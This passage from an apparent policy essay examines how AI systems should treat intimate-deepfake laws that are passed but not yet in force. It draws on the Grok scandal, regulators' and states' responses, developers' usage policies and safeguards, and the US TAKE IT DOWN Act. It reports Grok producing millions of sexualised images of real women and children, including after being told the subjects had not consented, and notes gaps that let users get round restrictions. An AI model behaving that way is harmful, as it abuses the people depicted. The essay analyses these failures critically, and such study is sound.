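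It seems most defensible for an AI to follow the law in force by default and to refuse early only when three conditions hold: the legislature has enacted the final text, the delay exists for the authorities' benefit, and the user loses nothing legitimate by being refused. Section 138 met all three from the day of Royal Assent. The AI should still be honest about its reason. On 5 February 2026 it could have told the man that it would not make the picture and that Parliament had voted to ban making it, but it should not have said that making it was already a crime.

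### Comparisons with other areas of law

Three established legal rules look relevant to the gap, and none of them quite fits.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids states to convict anyone of an act that was not a crime when they did it. This protects the man who made his picture on 5 February from prosecution under section 138. It does not entitle him to anyone's help in making it, since a refusal is not a conviction or a penalty. The European Court of Human Rights has also limited how far people can rely on a permission that is disappearing. In *S.W. v United Kingdom* (1995), a man convicted of raping his wife argued that English law had still given husbands immunity at the time. The Court rejected his complaint because judges had been steadily cutting back the immunity, and he could reasonably have foreseen its end. The case concerned judge-made law, so it could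 not justify bringing forward a commencement date fixed by regulations. But it suggests that people who rely on the old law deserve less sympathy when their conduct is seriously wrong and the change is plainly coming.

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification, or agreed to be bound by one not yet in force, must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. For a state that has agreed to be bound, the duty lasts only while entry into force "is not unduly delayed". If the same limit applied to section 138, it would have been hard to meet by the winter. The duty is also much narrower than full compliance, and it rests on the state's own signature, whereas the man with the photograph had made no such commitment.

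The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar conclusion about directives, which set goals that member states must write into national law by a deadline. In *Inter-Environnement Wallonie* (1997), an environmental association challenged an order on waste that the Walloon region had made before the deadline for a new directive. The Court held that a state need not carry out a directive early, but must not take measures in the meantime that would seriously compromise the result the directive requires. That duty, too, falls on the state, and a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on private individuals.

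Both rules suggest a duty weaker than early compliance, namely not to use the waiting period to defeat the purpose of the coming law. One private picture would hardly do that. A website that offered thousands of customers a last chance to make their images before 6 February would come much closer, because the creation offence does not cover images made before that date. An AI agent asked to build or advertise such a site would have had a better legal analogy for refusing than an image model asked for one picture.

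A closer precedent in English law is the *Fire Brigades Union* case (1995), in which the Home Secretary had decided not to commence a statutory scheme for compensating victims of violent crime and had introduced a cheaper one instead. The House of Lords held that he had no duty to commence it on any particular date, but that he had to keep the question under consideration and could not act as though Parliament had never passed the scheme. An enacted provision can therefore have some legal effect before it commences, though in that case it constrained the minister who could commence it and gave ordinary people no new duty.

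### What the research says about pending law

O'Keefe and colleagues end their article with ten research questions, and none covers what an AI should do about a law that has been passed but is not yet in force. The closest ones concern which laws an AI should follow, how it should decide whether an action would probably be illegal, and how rigorously it should comply. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent might predict how a court would rule. That method favours the law-in-force rule, because a court would have acquitted anyone charged under section 138 for an image made before 6 February. But they offer it for cases where the law is unclear, and it was clear that the offence did not yet apply.

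Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) adapt the idea to international law in *Treaty-Following AI*, proposing that states deploy AI agents that refuse to breach a designated treaty. They list the conditions for entry into force among ordinary treaty clauses, so an agent could often learn from the text when its obligations begin. They also suggest that states could designate an agreement that is not legally binding and have their agents treat it as hard law. The agents would then follow the agreement because the states had designated it, even though it had no legal force.

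A legislature could borrow this approach. Parliament could have required companies, from Royal Assent, to make their image generators refuse these requests, while giving police and courts until February to prepare for prosecutions. Developers would not have had to guess what Parliament wanted in the meantime, and no AI would have had to decide for itself whether a delay was justified.

### Northern Ireland and Scotland

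Section 138 created the offences for England and Wales only, but other parts of the United Kingdom are considering similar ones. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice has consulted on making it an offence to create, request, share or threaten to share sexually explicit deepfakes of adults. A 1978 order already covers deepfake indecent images of children there. According to Bailie's (2026) briefing for Assembly members, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, dated 28 August, the Justice Minister intended to add the new offences to that bill by amendment at Consideration Stage, when members debate and vote on the details. The Scottish Government was at an earlier stage and had recently consulted on offences of creating and requesting intimate images, similar to those in England.

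On those facts, neither the law-in-force rule nor the enacted-law rule gives an AI a reason to refuse a man in Belfast who wants a private deepfake of an adult colleague. The likely-bills rule might, given the minister's stated plan. But the AI would then be enforcing an amendment that the Assembly had not yet voted on and that could still change, as the English offence did when it lost its motive requirement in its final weeks in the Lords. A developer can still refuse him under its own policy, and may well prefer one policy for Belfast, Glasgow and Leeds. If it refuses, it should say that the reason is its own policy, because English law does not apply in Belfast.

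## The Grok images and xAI's response

In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI owned the social network X and made Grok, its chatbot. Anyone on X could ask Grok's public account to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result publicly. From late December 2025, huge numbers of users asked it to undress women and children. Grok typically refused to produce nudity but would put real people in revealing clothes, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

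Because Grok's account answered in public, a single request could get an image both created and shared. In England, only the sharing was a crime at the time. A user could argue that the account did the sharing, but that argument is weak if he knew it would post its answer.

### Counting the images

Interest in Grok's images rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk posted one of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The three New York Times reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of these images, one to detect women and one to classify whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of all the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised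 images of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok made between 29 December and 8 January. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, an article in The Decoder, reports that 12,995 of the sample were sexualised, which scales up to about three million. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to more than 23,000. Because 101 is a small count, sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

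Other researchers got different percentages. AI Forensics reported in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53 per cent of about 20,000 images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Google's Gemini model classified 2 per cent of the images as showing somebody aged 18 or younger, a category that includes 18-year-old adults. The independent researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share at 85 per cent, according to TechSpot. The researchers covered different days and used different definitions. For instance, the Center counted anyone in swimwear, while the Times counted only women.

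None of these figures is a count of crimes. The Star's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualised images, research says* (2026) points out that the Center did not say how many people had consented, and an ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside the English definition of an intimate image. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This overstates what the sample shows, because a sexualised image of a child does not meet every country's legal definition of abuse material.

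Even if only a tenth of the three million images met a criminal definition, that would be 300,000 in eleven days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

The people depicted included Taylor Swift, Selena Gomez, Kamala Harris and Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister. Conger and colleagues found that many others seemed to be ordinary X users. One woman replied to a picture of herself, demanding that it be taken down and saying she had never given permission.

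### From "lapses in safeguards" to a location rule

The first response came from the Grok account, which had posted by 3 January that "we've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them" (quoted in Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). It is hard to know how far a chatbot's post represents company policy. X then said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This made users responsible without changing the feature.

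X restricted image creation to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to The Independent. The number of images fell sharply, but Futurism noted that subscribers could still undress people in images. The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) says non-subscribers could still edit images.

The main change came on 14 January. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) quotes X's announcement of "technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. This ban applied worldwide, including to paying users. X also blocked Grok from generating such images of real people without a source photograph, but only in jurisdictions where they are illegal.

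### What a local-law rule has to know

The second part is close to crime-only law-following. To apply it, the system has to determine where the user is, what the law there currently forbids, and whether that includes the picture.

The user's location is the easiest of these to check, since an internet address usually indicates the country, but whose location should count is less obvious. Suppose a man in a country with no such offence generates a picture of a woman in Manchester and posts it on X, where her colleagues see it. A check on his location alone would let him make the picture. The English creation offence may well not apply to him either, but X has duties under British law about what people in the UK can see. The company would therefore also need to check the viewer's location.

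A list of countries is also too coarse, because the law can differ within a country. Minnesota bans sexually explicit AI deepfakes, and Musk's company has challenged the ban. The US Justice Department sided with the company, but a federal judge refused to block the ban in September, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). A rule that AI must obey local law has to account for rulings like this one as well as new statutes.

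In England, creating an intimate deepfake stayed legal for 23 days after the announcement. During that time, a rule of following only local law would have stopped Grok's public account from posting one at a user's request but let the same user make one privately. If xAI blocked both from the start, it complied with the ban on creation before the ban took effect.

X used clothing to decide what counts as intimate. This test is much easier for software to apply than a statutory definition, but it matches the definition badly. It covers an ordinary bikini but could miss a fully dressed woman in a sexual pose, or one drenched in fluid that is meant to look sexual. English law probably covers the last two but not the bikini. The clothing test also ignores consent. A swimwear designer who wants to see herself in her own design is refused just like a stranger who wants to humiliate her, and the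 ban would presumably cover Musk's own bikini picture.

The rule still allows users to generate such images wherever doing so is legal. This probably matters most to famous people, because a model can produce a recognisable likeness of a film star without a photograph but usually needs one for an office worker. The worldwide ban on edits protects the office worker. It dealt with most of what had gone wrong and did not depend on any country's law.

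### How the restrictions held up

A week after the announcement, Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account on X did not respond to most requests for images of women in bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that the restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, where users could still generate sexual content privately.

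In tests by Reuters, Grok continued to generate sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). An AI system normally can't check consent, which is a fair excuse for misjudging it. But these users had told Grok there was none, and a human retoucher who went ahead after being told this could not have claimed a reasonable belief in consent.

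The British regulator Ofcom announced in February that its researchers would test X and Grok using their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. In an update on 14 October, Ofcom reported a fault in X's age checks but gave no result for the restriction on images of real people. It said xAI had blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on the standalone service in January, which is hard to reconcile with the Times report. The block may have come after the reporters looked, or it may have applied only in Britain.

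The January measure left out some of the company's own products, and Grok applied its limits inconsistently. Nobody reported that Grok had misidentified a user's country or got that country's law wrong, so these failures seem to have had little to do with geography. The episode is therefore fairly weak evidence about whether a refusal rule can follow local criminal law. It is better evidence that a rule written for one product does little if the same model is available through another.

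### Why the Online Safety Act missed the Grok app

The Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom enforces, broadly covers services where users share content with each other, search services, and services that publish pornography. In a statement of 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it lets people interact only with the chatbot itself, does not search multiple websites or databases for its answers, and cannot generate pornography.

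A chatbot that fails one of those tests is only partly covered by the Act. An image it makes without searching the internet is covered only if users can share it with other users of the chatbot or if it is pornographic. For pornography, the provider's duty is to check users' ages so that children can't see it.

Two identical pictures could therefore have different legal consequences for the company. If Grok's account posted one on X, it was content on a social network, and X had to assess the risk of such images, take steps to prevent them and remove them quickly. None of those duties applied if the Grok app showed the same picture to one user. Ofcom could ask xAI whether a child might see the picture, but not whether the woman in it had consented to it. Ofcom therefore investigated X and said publicly that it could not investigate standalone Grok for creating illegal images.

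The gap concerned only companies. From 6 February, a man in England who made an intimate deepfake in the app was committing an offence whether or not Ofcom regulated the app. But the police would have to find him, whereas a duty on the company could prevent the image from being made.

Ofcom said that any new powers were a matter for the government and Parliament, and that the technology secretary had promised to look at how the law should treat chatbots. In the meantime, Ofcom relied on persuasion. By October, xAI had stopped people with UK internet addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic images through standalone Grok, and had barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations with UK users. These restrictions also depend on the user's location, and they are much broader than the criminal law requires. Ofcom aimed to protect children, but the image block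 appears to apply to adults too, and to pornography that shows no real person. If xAI lifted its separate block on images of real people, the Act as Ofcom described it in February would give the regulator no clear way to restore it.

### Ofcom's case and the censorship complaint

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January and opened its formal investigation a week later. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to block the site in the UK.

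Musk responded on X that the British government wanted any excuse for censorship, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*. In its announcement of the investigation, which Mann (2026) describes at length in *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*, Ofcom says it is "not a censor", because platforms decide whether a particular post is illegal and the regulator judges only whether their precautions are adequate. It adds that the Act is meant to protect people in the UK and does not require platforms to restrict what people elsewhere can see.

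That answer is good but incomplete. A company that faces a fine of a tenth of its revenue has a reason to remove lawful posts as well, to be safe. Blocking X would also silence millions of people who had never made a deepfake, and Ofcom cites the effect on free expression as a reason to seek such orders rarely. But the complaint is a weak defence of these images, most of which made no argument that required undressing a stranger. It has more force for satire of politicians, who were about a third of the roughly 350 public figures in the AI Forensics study, though even there a cartoonist can mock a minister without a realistic picture of her in her underwear.

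In October, Ofcom dropped the part of the case about children's access to pornography because X had fixed its age checks. It kept the parts about illegal content and users' complaints, but had not yet decided whether X had broken the law. If it thinks X has, it must issue a provisional decision and hear X's response before making a final one.

### The other investigations

The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces British data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI on 3 February. It is examining whether they used personal data lawfully in developing and running Grok, and whether they built in safeguards against harmful altered images. The office can examine the standalone service because data protection law applies whether or not anyone shares the picture. The investigation was still open at the end of October, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants,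 One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). The Commissioner had paused a separate review of xAI's data practices because of it. The other ten developers in that review had made or promised changes.

The European Commission opened its case against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X had to assess Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. This seems clearly right for the account that posts on X, but the separate app is a harder case. The Commission has fined X €120 million under the same Act, but over other matters. It had still not decided the Grok case on 3 December, the week a new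 EU ban on nudification tools took effect. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has.

Some governments moved much faster. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans on Grok in January. India demanded that X remove obscene material and report on its compliance, and French ministers referred X to prosecutors, according to Zeale. A government can ban a chatbot without a long inquiry into risk assessments, but the ban also cuts off everyone who uses it for other purposes.

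### Lawsuits in the United States

On 23 November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several Musk companies, including X and the maker of Grok, by then called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports that both states rely on consumer protection law. The states therefore do not have to prove that anyone at the company intended a particular image, which is a difficulty with criminal charges. Virginia says that X's January statements about its new restrictions were false or misleading, because users could still make the images through the app and website. It also says that limiting the feature to subscribers "simply made that generation profitable". Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and a court order against further ones.

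The company replied that it had tightened its protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool, and that non-consensual explicit images of real people have no place in Grok. It called attempting to create such material "a serious crime" and said that people who do it should face prosecution. That is broadly right for abuse images of children, but for images of adults it depends on the place. In England, trying and failing to create an intimate deepfake is not a crime under the creation offence. In its own January rule, which allowed some images wherever they were legal, the company also assumed that the law differs from place to place.

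Private lawsuits over the images have mostly been held up by disputes about which court should hear them. The commentator Ashley St. Clair sued in New York over sexually explicit images that she says Grok made of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service did not allow her to sue in New York. Clough (2026) reports in *Ashley St. Clair Can't Toss XAI Forum Clause Suit* that a federal judge in Texas refused in October to dismiss xAI's case. Konnath (2026) reports in *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* that a judge in California declined to pause a proposed class action by women depicted in Grok deepfakes or move it to Texas. Neither ruling decided whether xAI is liable for the images. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, which alleges that xAI reused abusive outputs to train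 the model.

Virginia's case also rests on its claim that most major AI developers had designed their products so that nobody could use them to make sexualised images, while xAI chose to leave those safeguards out. If the court accepts this, other companies' voluntary limits could help to show what xAI's customers were entitled to expect.

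## Developers' own bans on intimate deepfakes

The voluntary limits that Virginia relies on are older than most of the offences. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all banned sexual content from their products at least two years before England made it a crime to create an intimate deepfake. They mostly used broad rules against anything sexually explicit, and named intimate deepfakes only later.

### What the companies banned, and when

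OpenAI opened its image generator DALL·E 2 to a limited group of users in 2022. Mozilla Foundation's *Computer says no* reports that the content policy barred them from creating, uploading or sharing images that were not "G-rated". G is the American film rating for all ages, so this ruled out nudity even with consent. OpenAI also rejected uploads with realistic faces and, according to a notice copied into the forum thread *New DALL-E content sharing policy*, attempts to create the likeness of any public figure. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI had blocked the editing of real faces because it feared sexual and political deepfakes.

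Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2023), dated 14 March, barred users from generating sexually explicit content except for scientific, educational, documentary or artistic purposes. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a similar rule in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), effective that September. Neither policy mentioned intimate deepfakes, but their general rules already covered the most obvious cases, such as a pornographic picture of a colleague. The rules were less clear about milder images. A picture of a colleague in her underwear is intimate under English law, but a user could argue that it isn't pornography.

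Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), dated 17 December, added "non-consensual intimate imagery" to its list of prohibited uses. Google's *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* said the update introduced no new policies, so by Google's account the ban already existed. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), effective that June, did not use the term. The current version, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to Hindustan Times' *What did Anthropic say about abusing Claude AI*, does use it. It bans creating such images, distributing them, threatening to share them and making tools designed to produce them, which are most of the acts legislatures choose from when they write offences.

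OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid "non-consensual intimate content". A separate clause bans using a person's likeness without their consent in ways that could make people think it is authentic.

By September 2024, GitHub, Microsoft's site for sharing software, had banned the sharing of software that is designed for making non-consensual intimate imagery, or that encourages or suggests that use, according to a White House announcement (2024).

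| Date | Company rule | Criminal offence |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI limits DALL·E 2 to "G-rated" images | – |
| March 2023 | Google bans sexually explicit output | – |
| September 2023 | Anthropic bans pornographic output | – |
| January 2024 | – | Sharing an intimate deepfake (England and Wales) |
| By September 2024 | GitHub bans tools for making them | – |
| December 2024 | Google bans them by name | – |
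| May 2025 | – | Publishing one (US federal law) |
| February 2026 | – | Creating or requesting one (England and Wales) |

The companies banned the creation of intimate deepfakes before English law did. Whether they were also earlier on sharing depends on whether a general ban on sexual content counts, since Google's explicit rule came almost eleven months after the English offence. Some legislatures acted earlier still, such as Virginia's, which made it a crime to share faked intimate images in 2019, before any of these products existed.

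### Joint pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI have also signed the "Safety by Design" principles for generative AI, published in April 2024 by All Tech Is Human and Thorn, a non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* lists the three phases of a product's life that the principles cover as develop, deploy and maintain. The principles concern abuse of children, so a company could follow all of them and still let users make fake nude images of real adults.

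The pledges that the White House announced on 12 September 2024 did cover adults. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI made three promises:

- to source training data responsibly and safeguard it from image-based sexual abuse
- to test their models repeatedly for abusive output during development
- to remove nude images from training data "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model"

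Common Crawl, whose archive of web pages many developers train on, made only the first promise. Google, Meta, xAI and Stability AI made none of them, although the announcement listed other measures by Google and Meta. Each company decides when the third promise applies. The announcement set no deadlines or penalties, and the administration that negotiated the promises left office four months later.

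The payment services Cash App and Square promised to curb payments to companies that produce, solicit or publish this material. This may matter more than it sounds, because websites that sell fake nudes need to get paid, even though they will not sign a pledge about training data.

Signatories have since published some figures. In a letter to two US senators in December 2024, Park (2024), a policy head at OpenAI, wrote that the company had reported 3,252 pieces of content to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such reports, in the first half of that year. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) reports 859 known abuse images that users uploaded over almost a year. Neither company gave a number for intimate deepfakes of adults, whether attempted, refused or made, so outsiders cannot judge from these reports how well the part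 of the pledges that covers adults has worked.

In May 2025, eight months after the White House announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that it was still "in the process of adopting" measures to keep non-consensual images out of its training data. The risk was smaller for Anthropic because Claude did not produce images or video at the time. But a text model can still help someone write software that makes such images, which is presumably why Anthropic's current policy mentions tools.

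### Where a ban takes effect

Suppose the man in Leeds uploads his colleague's photograph to a service that runs on the developer's own servers and asks for a nude. A ban could stop him at several points.

A company's usage policy is a contract that lets it close a user's account, but the text itself does not prevent the user from generating a deepfake. Written behaviour guidelines come closer to preventing it because they concern the model's conduct, not the user's. The May 2024 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, told models not to produce content unsuitable for work. Such guidelines only help if the company trains the model to follow them.

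Filtering the training data is the earliest safeguard. Park wrote that OpenAI removes sexually explicit material during training, and a model trained on little nudity is worse at drawing it. Filtering is also the crudest method, because it removes medical illustration and life drawing along with abusive material, and the model may still be able to produce some nudity. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* acknowledges that, in a few edge cases, early versions of that model could produce nudity in a medical context.

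In refusal training, the developer teaches the model to decline certain requests. A model trained this way can consider what the user tells it, such as that the woman has said no. But the man in Leeds has no reason to mention that, and trained behaviour can be inconsistent, as Grok's was.

Filters check what users submit and what the model produces. Some compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known images. Park wrote that OpenAI checks all image uploads, except those of some exempted customers, against fingerprints from Take It Down, a service for people whose intimate images date from before they turned 18. This would not catch the man in Leeds, because his colleague is an adult and no fingerprint list includes a clothed photograph from the company website. Anthropic said in 2025 that it was still looking for adequate technology to match intimate images of adults.

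A classifier estimates what a request or picture contains, and can catch a nude that the model should have refused to make. OpenAI added a filter to DALL·E 3 that removed generated pictures of public figures, but such a filter can only recognise people it has been set up to recognise, which does not include private individuals such as office workers. Classifiers also cannot determine whether the person shown consented, so the practical answer is to block all nudity, or all nudity based on a real photograph. OpenAI at first let only a small group of users upload pictures of people to its video generator, Sora.

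Developers act against accounts last, after a violation. In DALL·E 2's early months, OpenAI said that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05 per cent of downloaded or publicly shared images, and that reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those as violations, which led to account deactivations. That is no more than about 15 images in every 100,000, for all kinds of violation. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for the second half of 2025, also for all kinds of violation. A ban deters people who value their account, but has much less effect on someone who can open another.

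People depicted in a picture can sometimes complain to the developer themselves. Google, for example, has a complaint form for people whose likeness another user has generated or altered with its Gemini app without their explicit consent. They have to know about the picture first, and they cannot use the form to have it removed.

A developer has less control over how a model is used once it releases the weights, the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. Stability AI released the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, under a licence that forbade using it to harass people or exploit children. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot see requests, check outputs or close an account. The licence still binds users, but the developer will rarely learn that someone has broken it. The effects of data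 filtering and refusal training remain in the released weights, but these safeguards are weaker there because users can alter the model and the developer cannot recall it. A host such as GitHub can remove a tool from its site but cannot delete the copies people have already downloaded.

The criminal law applies no matter who runs the model. Someone who makes an intimate deepfake on their own laptop commits the English creation offence just as they would on a company's server, though the police are much less likely to find out. So for downloadable models, developers' most important decisions come before release.

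### Policy compared with law

Company rules are in most respects broader than the law. A performer who generates nude pictures of herself breaks no English law, but Anthropic's and Google's rules forbid it. Their rules also forbid sexual pictures of people who don't exist. The comparison is less clear for satire. The English offence doesn't cover an obvious cartoon of a naked minister, and OpenAI's clause on likenesses doesn't seem to either, because it requires some risk of confusion. But OpenAI's clause on intimate content has no such requirement, so a reviewer could still treat the cartoon as a violation.

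Policies can also ignore differences between countries. Anthropic, for instance, defines a child as anyone under 18 "regardless of jurisdiction".

A defendant who claims a reasonable excuse in an English court gets a public hearing and can appeal, whereas Google decides the exceptions to its own policy. It may make them for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. The 2023 version allowed exceptions only for sexually explicit content, but the 2024 version allows them across the whole policy, which as written includes non-consensual imagery. Google seems unlikely to make an exception for that, but if it did, the woman in the picture would have no right to be heard. OpenAI lets users appeal against enforcement, but it handles the appeals itself.

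Developers can relax their own rules quickly. OpenAI banned uploads of real faces in 2022, but by 20 September that year it was letting users edit them, as Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022) reports. Gizmodo quotes the company telling users that many of them missed trying out outfits and hairstyles on themselves. The change, which OpenAI made by email, was defensible because the company said its detection had improved and it still required the consent of the people shown. OpenAI has also relaxed its ban on depicting public figures. Its *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* prohibits non-consensual intimate imagery, but says that the newer image generator can often depict public figures and offers a form for those who object.

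The clearest recent test is OpenAI's plan for an "adult mode" in ChatGPT. In December 2024 Park described a ban on erotic content across all of OpenAI's tools. Ten months later the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. Shrivastava, in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*, gives December 2025 as the first target date. The launch slipped, and in March 2026 OpenAI put it on indefinite hold. A spokesperson said that other work had a higher priority but that the company still believed in "treating adults like adults", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, adds that a senior policy executive had opposed the plan and that investors were worried, with the Grok scandal as a warning. In September the mode had no launch date and ChatGPT still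 restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI has loosened its usage policies more than it has loosened ChatGPT. The current policies contain no general ban on sexual content for adults, only bans on non-consensual content and on anything involving or aimed at minors. Adults cannot currently generate erotica on ChatGPT because of how OpenAI has set up the product, and OpenAI could change that setup without changing the policies.

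OpenAI's rules would still have banned intimate deepfakes in adult mode. Altman said the mode would not turn ChatGPT into a porn generator. But once a company allows some nudity, it has to ask whether the woman in a picture is real and whether she has agreed, questions that don't arise if it bans all nudity.

### Do company bans make crime-only law-following unnecessary?

There is a good argument that developers' own bans on intimate deepfakes make a separate rule to refuse whatever the criminal law forbids unnecessary. A hosted image model whose developer bans all sexual images should refuse to make a deepfake for a man in Leeds, both before and after the creation offence came into force, and for a man in Belfast. It doesn't need to know when the offence took effect or guess what the user intends. Adding the separate rule would change none of these answers.

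These policies already include a version of that rule. Anthropic bars users from violating any applicable law in their jurisdiction, and Google has a similar clause. When the English creation offence took effect, those clauses began to cover making an intimate deepfake in England, with no change to their wording. This made no practical difference because the policies already banned such images under another heading.

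One objection is that these bans depend on commercial choices. OpenAI shelved adult mode because it had other priorities, which could change. xAI sold a permissive product when its competitors did not, and limited it only after a scandal. O'Keefe and colleagues' worry about who chooses an AI's values also applies, since nobody elected the people who write these policies, and their rules also block uses by consenting adults and satirists.

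The complaint about authority seems overstated for the images themselves. A retoucher may turn down work she dislikes, and a company that declines to make a nude of somebody's colleague is not governing anyone. The complaint is stronger where a few companies control most of the good tools, because a performer refused by one is likely to be refused by the others. Even then, it concerns the lawful images that the bans catch and gives no reason to make unlawful ones.

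The point about commercial choice is stronger, and it suggests that crime-only law-following could be useful as a minimum. If a developer relaxed its rules on adult content, a model that also followed the criminal law would still have to refuse to make a non-consensual intimate image wherever making one is a crime. But a developer who trains a model to obey the criminal law has probably banned these images already. The minimum would do the most good at companies that want to sell them, and those companies are unlikely to adopt it unless a legislature gives them a reason to. English law has started to do this by offering a defence to suppliers of image tools who took all reasonable steps to prevent abuse.

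## The United States: the TAKE IT DOWN Act

US federal law makes it a crime to publish an intimate deepfake, but not to make one. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, created the offence. In *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, the law professor Miers traces the Act to an incident in October 2023, when students used "nudify" tools to turn two classmates' social media photographs into fake explicit images.

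The Act's criminal offences took effect as soon as it was signed, without a delay like the 232-day wait in England. Platforms had a year to prepare for a separate duty to remove images, which took effect on 19 May 2026.

### The offences

The Act creates separate offences depending on whether the person depicted is an adult or a minor, and whether the image is authentic or a digital forgery. A digital forgery is a computer-made intimate depiction of an identifiable person that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. The table shows the maximum prison terms.

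| Person shown | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Publishing: 2 years. Threatening to publish: 2 years | Publishing: 2 years. Threatening to publish: 18 months |
| Minor (under 18) | Publishing: 3 years. Threatening to publish: 3 years | Publishing: 3 years. Threatening to publish: 30 months |

To convict someone of publishing a digital forgery of an adult, a prosecutor must prove all of the following:

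- The accused knowingly published it through an interactive computer service, a term that covers most websites and apps, in interstate or foreign commerce.
- The person shown is identifiable and did not consent to its publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting.
- What it depicts is not a matter of public concern.
- The accused intended the publication to cause harm, or it did cause her psychological, financial, reputational or other harm.

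The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, duress, misrepresentation or coercion. Someone who lies about their plans for a picture therefore does not get valid consent. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to somebody, does not establish consent to its publication.

Unlike the English offences, the Act does not mention a reasonable belief in consent. The word "knowingly" modifies publishing, but Miers reads it as also covering the lack of consent. That is plausible, because federal courts often presume that such a word applies to the facts that make conduct criminal. If she is right, someone who honestly but unreasonably believed that a colleague had agreed would have a defence in the United States but not in England.

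The definition of "intimate" is also narrower than the English one. It covers bare genitals, the pubic area, the anus and female nipples, and sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. A realistic fake of a colleague standing in her underwear can be an intimate image in England but generally isn't one under the federal Act. The Act was already in force at the time of the Grok images of January 2026, but a picture of a woman in a bikini is not a digital forgery under it.

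The public-concern element comes from the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The Congressional Research Service's legal briefing for Congress, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), explains that the Supreme Court treats speech as a matter of public concern if it relates to political, social or other community concerns, or is of legitimate news interest. A forgery of a senator might meet that test more easily than one of an office worker.

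The offence involving a digital forgery of a minor requires that the accused intended to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the minor, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. It has no element concerning consent, public concern or harm. If the image counts as child pornography or as an obscene depiction of child sexual abuse under older federal statutes, prosecutors must use those statutes instead.

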